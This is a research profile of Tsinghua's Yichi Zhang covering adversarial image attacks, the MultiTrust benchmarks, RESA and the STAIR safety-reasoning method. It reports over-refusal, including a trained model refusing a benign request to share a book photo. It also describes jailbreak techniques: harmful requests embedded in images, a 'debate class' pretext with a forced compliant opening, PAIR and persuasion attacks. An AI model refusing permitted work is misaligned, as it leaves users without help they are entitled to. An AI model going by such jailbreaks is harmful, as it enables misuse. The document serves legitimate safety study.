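# Yichi Zhang: Tsinghua researcher on the trustworthiness and safety alignment of large models

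## Who is Yichi Zhang, and what led from adversarial attacks to large models?

Yichi Zhang is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on the trustworthiness and safety of large AI models. Zhang began with attacks on image recognition systems, moved on to measuring the trustworthiness of language models that also read images, and from 2025 worked on training language models to reason about risk before they answer. Zhang did nearly all of this work with others, repeatedly with Tsinghua colleagues Jun Zhu, Hang Su and Yinpeng Dong.

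### Education, colleagues and current position

Zhang entered Tsinghua's computer science department in August 2018 and added a second degree, in psychology, a year later. According to a February 2025 curriculum vitae (Zhang, 2025), Zhang finished both degrees in July 2022 and started a PhD under Zhu the following month. From July to September 2021, Zhang interned at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, working on advertising models and on the models that reorder recommendations for its video platform. From October 2022 to December 2023, Zhang was a research intern at the AI company RealAI, working on the safety and robustness of deep learning. Zhang's main papers on attacks appeared in 2023, during the RealAI internship.

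The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes thirteen researchers named Yichi Zhang and lists the one at Tsinghua as *Yichi Zhang 0012*. In November 2025 that entry held 22 preprints. Zhang is listed first on eight of them, and the co-authors include Dong on 18, Zhu on 16 and Su on 13. Zhu is Zhang's adviser, but Dong is the more regular co-author and appears on all 14 preprints from 2024 and 2025. On a personal homepage from early 2025, Zhang mentions working closely with Su and Dong.

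Zhu's group, TSAIL, also does a lot of work outside safety. Zhang is third author of its 2022 survey of physics-informed machine learning, which builds physical laws into neural networks, and eighth author of PINNacle, a benchmark for neural networks that solve partial differential equations. Zhongkai Hao led both projects, which are side work for Zhang.

Zhang has also helped organise workshops at large machine learning conferences. The CV lists *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)* at ICML 2024 and ViSCALE's *Test-time Scaling for Computer Vision* at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025. The CVPR workshop dealt with test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. The organisers wanted to know whether the gains that language models had made this way would carry over to vision, and how the extra computation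 would affect robustness and safety. Thirteen people organised it, including Zhu, Su, Dong and Philip Torr of Oxford. The programme entry for the second edition, *The 2nd Workshop on Test-time Scaling for Computer Vision*, held at CVPR on 3 June 2026, lists only Dong and Zhang.

Zhang's present position is less certain than the earlier dates. The homepage describes Zhang as a third-year PhD candidate looking for a visiting position from autumn 2025. Zhang later visited Mihaela van der Schaar's laboratory at the University of Cambridge and worked there on *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), according to a footnote in the paper, which gives no dates. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Siyuan Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Yichi Zhang and Su in Tsinghua's computer science department and Dong in its College of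 AI. The latest confirmed affiliation is also Tsinghua, as listed in *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in May 2026.

It is unconfirmed whether Zhang has finished the PhD, because an affiliation line does not distinguish a student from a graduate who has stayed on. An online aggregator of researcher profiles also lists an internship with Alibaba's Qwen team since 2025 and a visit to the University of Sydney that year. These are unconfirmed too, as neither is on Zhang's CV and the three papers from 2026 give only Tsinghua and Cambridge as Zhang's affiliations. The aggregator's dates for RealAI also differ from those on the CV, which is the better source because Zhang wrote it.

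The papers are the main record of Zhang's views, and the talks about them are mostly by colleagues. In *STAIR*, a recorded talk, Dong (2025) presented the group's method for training models to reason about risk. The same work had an oral slot at ICML on 17 July 2025, but ICML's programme page, *Oral 5A Safety and Security*, lists all ten authors without identifying the speaker. Only Conference Intel's *STAIR* names Zhang as the presenter, and this is weak evidence because the page appears to be a machine-written summary.

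### Attacks on systems that see

Zhang's early work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. Finding one is usually treated as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with the correct label y, and a model f whose error the loss L measures, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase it.

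The limit ε is a crude proxy for what a person would notice. A change can be numerically large and still look natural, so some researchers study "unrestricted" attacks, which drop the limit and only need to keep the image recognisable to people.

Zhang came to the subject through competitions, while still an undergraduate. Zhang's CV lists eighth place in a 2020 challenge on attacking object detectors and second place in a 2021 contest on unrestricted attacks against classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Zhang, Dong, Su and Zhu co-wrote the report on the 2021 contest with many others, a year before Zhang's PhD began. By December 2022 Zhang and Dong were on a five-person team that won the robustness track of another competition.

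The first research paper of Zhang's own was *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection*, a 2021 preprint on attacking object detectors. While a classifier gives a whole picture one label, a detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it, typically by scoring many candidate boxes. Hiding an object is therefore harder than getting it mislabelled, because the attack must suppress every box that would have caught it. Zhang's attack works with the object's contour, its outline against the background. The journal version, *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, appeared in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2023, with Zhang as first author and Su among the new co-authors.

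Zhang's work then moved to driving. At CVPR 2023, Zijian Zhu and Zhang, who shared first authorship, published a study of the robustness of 3D object detection with bird's-eye-view representations. A self-driving car needs to know where things are in space, which a box on a flat photograph doesn't show. Bird's-eye-view detectors convert sensor data into a common map of the scene from above and locate cars and pedestrians on it. Sharing a map could make the system more robust, because other views can compensate for a fault in one camera's view, but it could also give an attacker a single place where errors accumulate. Researchers have to test which effect is stronger, because the design alone doesn't settle it, and the answer may differ between accidental disturbances such as fog and deliberate ones.

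### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the best δ directly, which researchers call the white-box case. Commercial systems keep their weights private, but attackers can often still fool them because adversarial examples transfer. An image built to fool one model often fools another that the attacker has never examined. The attacker can therefore build the image using a public model, called the surrogate, and send it to the private one.

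Transfer is unreliable, though, because an image optimised against a single surrogate tends to exploit that surrogate's peculiarities. A common remedy is to attack an ensemble of several surrogates together, keeping only changes that work against all of them. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, which Huanran Chen led with Zhang as second author, examines this technique. It appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

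Of the early subjects, transfer matters most for what came later. Whether an attack on one model also works on another is a question about any two models that have learned from similar data, while contours and driving maps concern only particular kinds of vision systems. The question becomes pressing once outsiders can reach the most widely used models only through a chat window.

### Bard, and a perturbation that helps

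Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, was such a model and also a multimodal large language model (MLLM), which takes images as well as text as input. Many MLLMs have a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers that the language model processes along with the words. The old weakness can carry over through this encoder. If an altered image corrupts the encoder's output, the language model will produce fluent reasoning about something that is not in the image.

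*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* appeared as a preprint in September 2023. Dong was first of its nine authors, Huanran Chen second and Zhang sixth, so the study is better evidence of the group's direction than of Zhang's own initiative. It did contribute to what Zhang did next. In slides from 2024, hosted by Tsinghua University, Dong cites the Bard study among examples of how multimodal models go wrong, alongside stereotyping and the leaking of private information, and then presents MultiTrust, the benchmark on which Zhang is first author.

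Zhang's first paper as lead author on multimodal models was *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*. It appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and then at CVPR, where it was a "highlight", a distinction given to about the top 2.8 per cent. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels added to an image to help a model do a task better without changing the model's weights. In the notation above, it is again a δ added to x, but it is optimised to make the loss small, whereas an attack makes it large.

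In this sense, the paper continues the work on attacks, but with patterns meant to help models instead of harming them. Like that work, it examines whether a pattern trained on one model works on others. Fine-tuning every model separately for every task takes a lot of compute, and a single pattern that worked on many models would avoid that. Through the paper, Zhang learned how several MLLMs respond to the same altered image, which is close to what a comparative test of such models requires.

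That test, MultiTrust, followed in June 2024. It widened the question from robustness to trustworthiness, which Zhang and the other authors define as truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy together. Resistance to adversarial images, the whole subject of the 2023 papers, became one part of the robustness category. The same thirteen authors returned to the subject a year later in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

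Zhang kept working on attacks as well as defenses. In November 2024 Zhang was third author of a preprint on scaling laws for black-box attacks, which are made without access to the target's weights, and in 2025 Zhang was fourth author of a paper on attacks against language models.

### From altered pixels to safety training

With language models, researchers study harmful answers rather than misclassifications such as mistaking a stop sign for something else. A harmful answer may be accurate, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. Safety alignment is training that makes a model avoid such outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt or image designed to make the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. It resembles an adversarial example in purpose, but it need not be imperceptible and often consists of ordinary sentences, such as a harmful request presented as fiction.

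Two training methods come up throughout Zhang's later work. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model further on examples of the answers they want, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In symbols, for a prompt x with better answer w and worse answer l, DPO minimises

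−log σ( β [ log π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the fixed copy. SFT trains the model only on answers to imitate, while DPO also uses answers it should avoid.

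Both methods can teach a model to refuse, but refusing has two drawbacks. The first is over-refusal, which *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as rejecting benign queries that look harmful. A typical example is a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The second is the safety-performance trade-off, in which safety training often lowers a model's general ability. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes both this trade-off and the success of jailbreaks mainly to existing methods' reliance on direct refusal.

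The alternative that Zhang and these co-authors pursue depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so these steps can change the answer. Large reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are trained to produce a long chain of thought, chiefly to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. The steps can improve safety by letting the model work out what a request is for before it answers, but they are also output, and can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal.

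## What did MultiTrust find about multimodal models?

MultiTrust is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the trustworthiness of multimodal large language models. Zhang, Yao Huang of Beihang University and colleagues ran it on 21 models and concluded that adding vision to a language model tends to undo part of its safety training. Zhang and Huang share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and Zhang led the project with Dong. A year later, Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to 30 models as MultiTrust-X. They also compared eight existing ways of making models more trustworthy and added one of their own, RESA.

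### What the benchmark tests

The authors split each of the five aspects of trustworthiness in two and wrote 32 tasks to cover the ten parts.

| Aspect | Two parts | Example of a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Errors from the model's own limits; errors from misleading inputs | Answer questions about visual illusions |
| Robustness | Unusual inputs; adversarial attacks | Describe a photograph that an attacker has altered |
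| Safety | Toxic content; jailbreaking | Refuse a harmful request shown as text in an image |
| Fairness | Stereotypes; bias and preference | Judge people's fitness for a job from their photographs |
| Privacy | Awareness; leakage | Refuse to give a pictured celebrity's home address |

MultiTrust's tasks use about 23,000 image-text pairs. The benchmark adapts 20 datasets from earlier work and adds eight new ones, built partly with an image generator. It leaves out machine ethics because moral judgments vary between cultures.

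MultiTrust distinguishes two kinds of risk. Multimodal risks come from the images themselves, such as a harmful request hidden in a picture. Cross-modal impacts are changes in how a model handles a text-only task when someone adds an image that the task doesn't need. MultiTrust measures these impacts by running a task as text alone, then repeating it with irrelevant images (random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs) and with images related to the text. None of the nine earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison tested for cross-modal impacts.

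### How the scoring works

MultiTrust mostly measures accuracy on questions with a fixed answer, and it uses automatic judges for open answers. Two online moderation services rate toxicity. GPT-4 or a smaller classifier, often backed by a list of typical refusal phrases, checks whether a model refused.

GPT-4 also grades some answers for quality, and its grades had a correlation of 0.91 with human ones. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of grades rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) That figure is from a single task, which used X-rays, infrared pictures and other sensor images. People graded 20 samples per image category across 13 models, and agreement was lowest for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with vision, at 0.815. GPT-4 was given the correct answer each time, so the figure is poor evidence that it can judge whether an answer is harmful.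 *EviSafe* (2026), a later safety evaluation of vision-language models, cites both MultiTrust and a 2026 paper arguing that language-model judges "fail to reliably measure adversarial robustness".

MultiTrust converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. A model's overall score is the plain average of its ten sub-aspect scores, so a large gain on one can raise the overall score by several points. Models also earn credit for refusing on 11 of the 32 tasks, which favours cautious models.

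### Risks that come from images

The models of 2023 and 2024 were easy to attack through images. MultiTrust altered 100 photographs using a transfer attack from Zhang's earlier work, with six public vision encoders as surrogates. Most models' accuracy in describing the main object fell from above 90% to below 20%. Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, were much less affected, probably because their encoders were unlike the surrogates. MultiTrust notes that an attacker could remove this advantage by adding those encoders to the surrogates.

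Many models also complied with harmful requests written in the picture. These requests succeeded 80% of the time against LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, and 71% against InternLM-XC2, without any further trick. GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 refused nearly all malicious queries.

The evidence that training on images damages earlier safety training comes mainly from comparing two models built on Llama 2, a language model that its developers had already safety-trained. One version of MiniGPT-4 leaves Llama 2's weights unchanged, and it refused 79.5% of jailbreak prompts presented as images of text. mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers trained Llama 2 further on images, refused 14.5%. mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at recognising risky objects and uses, so weaker visual recognition doesn't explain its lower refusal rate. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not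 controlled.

### What an unnecessary image does

The clearest cross-modal result comes from a privacy test. Each prompt contains several people's passwords or other private details, with an instruction not to reveal them, and then asks for one of them. A trustworthy model should refuse, whether or not an image comes with the prompt. The refusal rates for three models were:

| Model | Text only | With irrelevant image | With relevant image |
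| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51% | 25.67% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38% | 27.87% | 13% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100% | 66.78% | 24% |

The irrelevant images halved LLaVA-NeXT's refusals, even though they carried no information about the request. With 100 text prompts, the 51% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall to 1.5% is harder to interpret because, while some relevant images showed only the type of information, such as the word "password", others showed all the private details, giving the model a second copy to read out. Models generally leaked more when the image contained all the details.

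One proposed explanation, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), is that an image related to the query may activate the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, and that developers often train this component without safety examples.

Images sometimes made models safer. GPT-4V refused 59% of privacy prompts when they were text-only, but more than 90% when they came with irrelevant images. In another task, models predicted how people would feel about various uses of personal data. The correlation between LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions and people's actual views fell from 0.48 with text alone to 0.00 with irrelevant images added, while GPT-4V's barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.73. An image that should make no difference can therefore change a model's behaviour, and the direction of the change varies between models.

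### Do newer models have the same problem?

MultiTrust's rankings are now out of date, but the effect has appeared again in later work. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) isolates it more cleanly by attaching the same blank white image to harmful requests and changing nothing else. On Pixtral-12B, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, the blank image raised the share of successful attacks from 48% to 81%. On another model it lowered the share, which is consistent with MultiTrust, where the effect also went in both directions.

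*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the concern to moral judgments and to newer systems, including Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It tested Gemini with safety settings adjusted to refuse less, so those results may overstate the problem for ordinary users. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that safety training in text does not automatically carry over to images, or the reverse. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports such a gap in models already deployed at scale. None of the models named here is among the strongest of late 2026, so it is still unclear how far the problem persists in the strongest models.

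### Are more capable models more trustworthy?

Across the 30 models in MultiTrust-X, general capability and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.69, up from 0.60 in the 2024 paper. Assuming a straight-line relation, capability accounts for about half of the variation in trustworthiness in this sample (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Zhang and colleagues conclude that capability contributes to trustworthiness but doesn't fully determine it.

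Even that slightly overstates the link between capability and trustworthiness. MultiTrust measured capability with two benchmarks, MME and MMBench, and also used material from MME in some of its truthfulness tasks, so part of the correlation is built in. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had also put more work into both capability and safety than most developers of open models, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. Many of the 30 models are closely related, such as the several variants of LLaVA, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent cases.

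GPT-4V had the highest overall score in MultiTrust, at 78.28. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 66.29, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59.60. Microsoft had trained it extensively for safety before its release, and its score shows how much that training matters. Most of the sub-aspects had little correlation with one another, so a model that does well on one may not do well on the rest.

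### Eight attempts to fix one model

MultiTrust-X tested eight published methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This gives more evidence about causes than a ranking of finished models, which differ in too many ways at once. In the table, "own-limits truthfulness" is the truthfulness sub-aspect that excludes misleading inputs. It is the closest thing in the benchmark to a measure of general ability.

| Method | What it does | Overall | Own-limits truthfulness | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaking |
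| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 48.45 | 54.06 | 28.45 | 37.37 |
| RLAIF-V | Trains on AI feedback to reduce invented details | 55.36 | 50.44 | 37.32 | 56.39 |
| VCD | Compares the model's predictions for a clean and a corrupted image | 45.53 | 52.64 | 29.75 | 28.53 |
| FARECLIP | Swaps in an attack-resistant image encoder | 50.24 | 45.56 | 75.00 | 45.40 |
| SimCLIP | Swaps in another such encoder | 50.06 | 45.29 | 76.42 | 34.58 |
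| VLGuard | SFT on 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals | 67.40 | 47.95 | 34.44 | 97.63 |
| SPA-VL | Preference training on a set of over 90,000 samples | 66.03 | 48.05 | 29.57 | 91.82 |
| ECSO | Turns images into text at the time of use | 50.92 | 51.89 | 31.01 | 59.20 |
| ETA | Evaluates and corrects answers at the time of use | 55.49 | 51.10 | 32.05 | 74.14 |

MultiTrust concludes that fixing one problem does not produce an overall improvement, which holds as a tendency. The robust encoders are the best example, since they raised adversarial robustness by more than 46 points and the overall score by less than two. RLAIF-V is an exception. MultiTrust reports that methods against invented details brought no significant gain in resistance to harmful content, but with RLAIF-V the jailbreaking score rose by 19 points and the score for protecting private information rose from 26.78 to 64.82.

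Every method lowered own-limits truthfulness. Much of VLGuard's safety gain came from teaching the model to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with 2,000 examples from SPA-VL, which contain fewer refusals, resistance to multimodal jailbreaks dropped from 99.63 to 57.50. But the SPA-VL version was better at identifying risks in pictures (76.75 against 67.26), a harmless task on which the VLGuard version often began its answers with "I'm sorry". The benchmark measures this kind of over-refusal only indirectly.

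The score for advanced reasoning about images fell from 61.27 to 50.79 after training on safety data alone. Adding 8,000 general examples to the safety data brought it up to 59.10, and using 15,000 didn't raise it further.

Changing the training method made a bigger difference to safety. On the password test, the SPA-VL model trained with DPO refused every request, while one trained with SFT on only the good answers refused about 10%. DPO did better on some tests of general ability and worse on others.

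The most important comparison for Zhang's later work was between training on direct answers and training on answers preceded by reasoning. The researchers kept VLGuard's safety examples but had GPT-4o write a chain of thought before each answer. The model trained on these scored 54.97 on advanced reasoning, against 50.79 with direct answers, and still resisted at least 98.75% of jailbreaks. Adding reasoning therefore recovered about two fifths of the ability lost through training on direct refusals. This is fairly good evidence that the reasoning helped, because the questions and final answers were identical, although the gain may partly come from training on text by a stronger model.

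Methods applied while the model is in use improved safety less, but they also reduced the model's abilities less. ECSO, for example, replaces the image with a caption, on the assumption that the language model will then apply its text-based safety training. MultiTrust attributes the limited gains to the methods' reliance on the base model's own ability to detect harm and write a safe answer.

### RESA and where its gain comes from

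RESA (Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment) builds on the chain-of-thought result. The group gives GPT-4o each image, question and answer from VLGuard and asks it to reason about the possible risks. They insert this reasoning before the original answer and train LLaVA-1.5-7B on these examples with supervised fine-tuning. In one version, they add 10,000 general examples in the same format. They can also replace the image encoder with FARECLIP. The group had already tried reasoning for safety in text-only models, including in STAIR.

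GPT-4o writes the reasoning for an answer that is already fixed, so it can justify a bad refusal. In one published example, a user asks for help sharing a picture of a book about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The reasoning lists ways sharing it could be inflammatory, and the model learns to refuse.

The authors present RESA as raising the overall score from 48.45 to 69.66, the best result for an open model in their ranking. They also report each step separately:

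| Version | Overall | Own-limits truthfulness | Adversarial robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.45 | 54.06 | 28.45 |
| VLGuard | 67.40 | 47.95 | 34.44 |
| RESA, safety data | 65.25 | 44.69 | 33.81 |
| RESA, safety and general data | 66.29 | 54.45 | 36.14 |
| RESA, safety data, new encoder | 69.66 | 41.73 | 76.04 |
| RESA, safety and general data, new encoder | 68.00 | 45.23 | 75.96 |

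Without the new encoder, both versions of RESA score below VLGuard, which uses plain refusals. The encoder adds 4.41 points to the overall score of the version trained on safety data. Adversarial robustness, one of ten equally weighted scores, rises by 42 points and so accounts for 4.2 of those 4.41 points. RESA therefore overtakes VLGuard because of the encoder, an existing component from other researchers, and not because of its reasoning.

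A fair test would give VLGuard the same encoder, but no such result is reported. In the three cases with published scores before and after adding FARECLIP, the overall score rose by 1.7 to 4.4 points. A similar gain would put VLGuard at about 69 to 72, level with RESA or ahead of it.

The version with the highest overall score is worse at ordinary tasks than the original model, with own-limits truthfulness down by 12 points. The case for reasoning depends on the version with general data and the old encoder, which scores 54.45 on own-limits truthfulness, slightly above the original model, and 98.66 on jailbreaking. Even for this version, the comparison with VLGuard is inexact, because RESA uses twice as many general examples and takes them from a newer dataset.

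In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding this kind of problem by reporting a profile across several dimensions and letting a critical safety failure override the average. For RESA, a profile would have shown the loss of ability alongside the gain in robustness.

### MMDT and the use of MultiTrust by others

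The closest alternative to MultiTrust is *MMDT*, which Xu, Jiawei Zhang of the University of Chicago, and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025. Its six categories are close to MultiTrust's five aspects, but it splits robustness in two and has hallucination in place of truthfulness. It mainly differs in coverage by also testing models that generate images from text. Xu and colleagues credit MultiTrust with covering all six categories for models that read images. MMDT doesn't treat cross-modal impacts as a category, so MultiTrust remains more useful for studying them.

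Scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable. For several MMDT categories, the team chose examples that other models had already failed, which lowers scores. The benchmarks can also rank models differently. The GPT-4 and Claude families lead across the aspects in MultiTrust-X, but among the image-reading models in MMDT, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most unequal outputs between social groups.

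Other researchers have used MultiTrust mostly as a reference point. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists it under requirements such as privacy and non-discrimination. *VMDT* (2025), which extends the approach to video, calls MMDT the most comprehensive benchmark for images because it covers both reading and generating them.

MMDT tests refusals better than MultiTrust does. Xu and colleagues measure separately how often a model lets a harmful request through and how often its answer is harmful. Mini-InternVL let through more harmful requests than LLaVA (93% against 85%) but gave harmful answers less often (44% against 62%). MMDT also penalises models that sacrifice historical accuracy for fairness. Llama 3.2 had some of the most equal outputs between groups, largely because it refused so many questions, but it scored lowest of the ten image-reading models on historical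 accuracy.

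## How does STAIR train a model to reason about risk?

STAIR (Safety Alignment with Introspective Reasoning) trains a text-only language model to examine a request for risks, step by step, before answering it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it more than doubled a score for resisting jailbreaks and also improved ordinary answers. Yichi Zhang and Siyuan Zhang are joint first authors of the paper. They and eight colleagues posted it in February 2025, and it was an oral at ICML that July. They have also released the code, data and trained models.

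### Why trained refusals fail

Standard safety training teaches a model to open its answer to a harmful request with something like "I'm sorry". Those first words largely determine the rest of the answer. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin differently, the model is likely to comply. Earlier researchers called this weakness shallow alignment.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained with ordinary DPO refused to help build a bot that spreads hate speech, but complied when the user described the bot as part of a game for a debate class and told the model to start with "Sure, I'm happy to help". The STAIR model listed ways people could misuse such a bot, then refused.

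STAIR borrows two terms from psychology, System 1 for fast, instinctive thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. It treats trained refusals as System 1 and aims for safety training that uses System 2. Prompting a model to reason isn't enough, because Llama's jailbreak score fell from 0.41 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect, when it was prompted to think step by step without further training.

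### Stage one: learning the format

The researchers first teach the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format. GPT-4o writes answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts and 10,000 harmful ones. Every answer starts with an analysis of the problem, continues through titled steps and ends with a separate final answer. If the reasoning shows that the request is harmful, the final answer must be a clear refusal. After discarding badly formatted and unsafe answers, the researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, slightly fewer than 20,000. RESA later used nearly the same method on a model that reads images.

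### Stage two: tree search and a reward for safety

In the second stage the model produces its own training data. The researchers need to know which reasoning steps tend to lead to good answers, and they find out with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. A Go program can judge a move by playing many games onwards from it and averaging the results. STAIR treats each reasoning step as a move and repeats this cycle, with a budget of 200 for each prompt:

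1. Starting from the prompt, the search moves down the tree of steps written so far. At each branch it takes the step with the highest v + 1.5√(ln N / n), where v is the step's average reward, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to the step before it. The first term favours steps that have done well, and the second favours steps the search has rarely tried.
2. At the end of an explored path, the model writes four alternative next steps.
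3. From one of these, chosen at random, the model continues to a final answer.
4. That answer earns a reward, and the search updates the average of every step on the path.

In mathematics the reward can simply be whether the answer is correct. Safety alignment has two goals, so STAIR combines a safety score S and a helpfulness score H, each between −1 and 1:

R = S·H + 2S

The authors wanted a reward that meets three conditions, which are easier to check in the form R = S(H + 2).

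- **Safe answers always earn more than unsafe ones.** H + 2 is always positive, so R is positive when S is positive and negative when S is negative.
- **Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.** Raising H by a small amount changes R by S times that amount.
- **If only one quality varies, the reward tracks that quality.** With S fixed at 1, R is H + 2, and with H fixed at −1, R is S. Search on harmless prompts therefore works as it would with helpfulness alone.

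Some examples:

| Answer | S | H | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer to a harmless question | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Vague harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Detailed harmful answer | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Judged on helpfulness alone, the detailed harmful answer would beat the refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the effect of H on R depends only on S, then every reward that meets the last two conditions has the form R = F(S)·H + S − C·F(S) + c. Here F(S) has the same sign as S and equals 1 at some chosen value of S, and C and c are constants. STAIR uses the simplest case that also meets the first condition, with F(S) = S, C = −1 and c = 0.

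Three other rewards from this family gave almost the same results, with jailbreak scores between 0.66 and 0.68. The authors conclude that the three conditions are critical. But they didn't test a reward that breaks the conditions, so the experiment only shows that the exact formula matters little.

The model rates the helpfulness of its own answers from 1 to 5 and labels each one safe or unsafe, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from −1 to 1. They supplement the safety rating with a rule based on the answer's length and whether it contains the word "sorry".

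The researchers then use DPO to train the model on pairs of steps that follow the same earlier steps but have clearly different average rewards. In the DPO formula given earlier, x becomes the prompt plus the shared steps, and w and l become the better and worse next step. The model can learn from these pairs where a chain of reasoning went wrong, whereas pairs of whole answers would only show that one chain was better than another.

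The process runs three times, with each newly trained model building the next set of trees. Each round uses 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary prompts. The second round also uses 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the third uses 2,000.

### Stage three: searching for a better answer

The last stage is optional and happens when the model is in use. It needs a process reward model, which can score reasoning before it is complete. The researchers make one from the trained Llama model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single score r. They train it on 70,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning from the search trees by minimising −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), so that it learns to score the better reasoning higher.

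The system can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the system compares partial answers after every step and extends only the highest-scoring ones.

### Results on two small models

The main safety test is StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4o judges how much a model helps with harmful requests. The headline score averages results under two jailbreaks. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite requests until they get past another, and PAP-Misrepresentation adds a persuasive false pretext to the request. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

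| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: StrongREJECT | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Qwen-2-7B: StrongREJECT | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.55% | 85.60% | 0.38 | 20.06% | 87.49% |
| Prompted to reason | 0.38 | 22.04% | 87.11% | 0.38 | 25.97% | 88.10% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 9.21% | 72.02% | 0.50 | 8.94% | 82.34% |
| DPO | 0.51 | 15.26% | 84.15% | 0.50 | 11.48% | 81.43% |
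| SACPO (two-step DPO) | 0.73 | 20.44% | 86.50% | 0.56 | 17.04% | 85.22% |
| Self-Rewarding | 0.46 | 26.41% | 88.10% | 0.51 | 14.69% | 87.34% |
| STAIR, stage one | 0.65 | 31.21% | 86.05% | 0.74 | 20.31% | 84.61% |
| STAIR, stage two | 0.88 | 38.66% | 87.64% | 0.85 | 26.31% | 85.75% |

STAIR was the safest method on both models, and it avoided the large drop in AlpacaEval scores that came with ordinary SFT and DPO. The best evidence that reasoning helps is the comparison between the SFT baseline and the stage-one model. GPT-4o wrote the refusals for both, but the baseline trained on all 50,000 examples in the dataset, including 3,000 jailbreaks, while the stage-one model trained on fewer than 20,000 examples and no jailbreaks. The stage-one model still resisted jailbreaks better.

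Stage one also accounts for about half of Llama's total gain on StrongREJECT and three quarters of Qwen's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from imitating a stronger model, although STAIR emphasises self-improvement.

The gains in general ability are less consistent. A simple prompt to reason raised Qwen's AlpacaEval score almost as much as STAIR did, and Qwen's GSM8K score fell slightly under STAIR. The final paper gives Llama's AlpacaEval score as 38.66% in its main results but 35.96% in a later comparison, both well above the original 25.55%.

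STAIR also doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When the researchers varied the share of safety examples in stage one, one improved as the other declined, though both stayed above the original model's level. On 219 highly toxic prompts from real conversations, Llama's refusal rate rose from 48% to only 70%.

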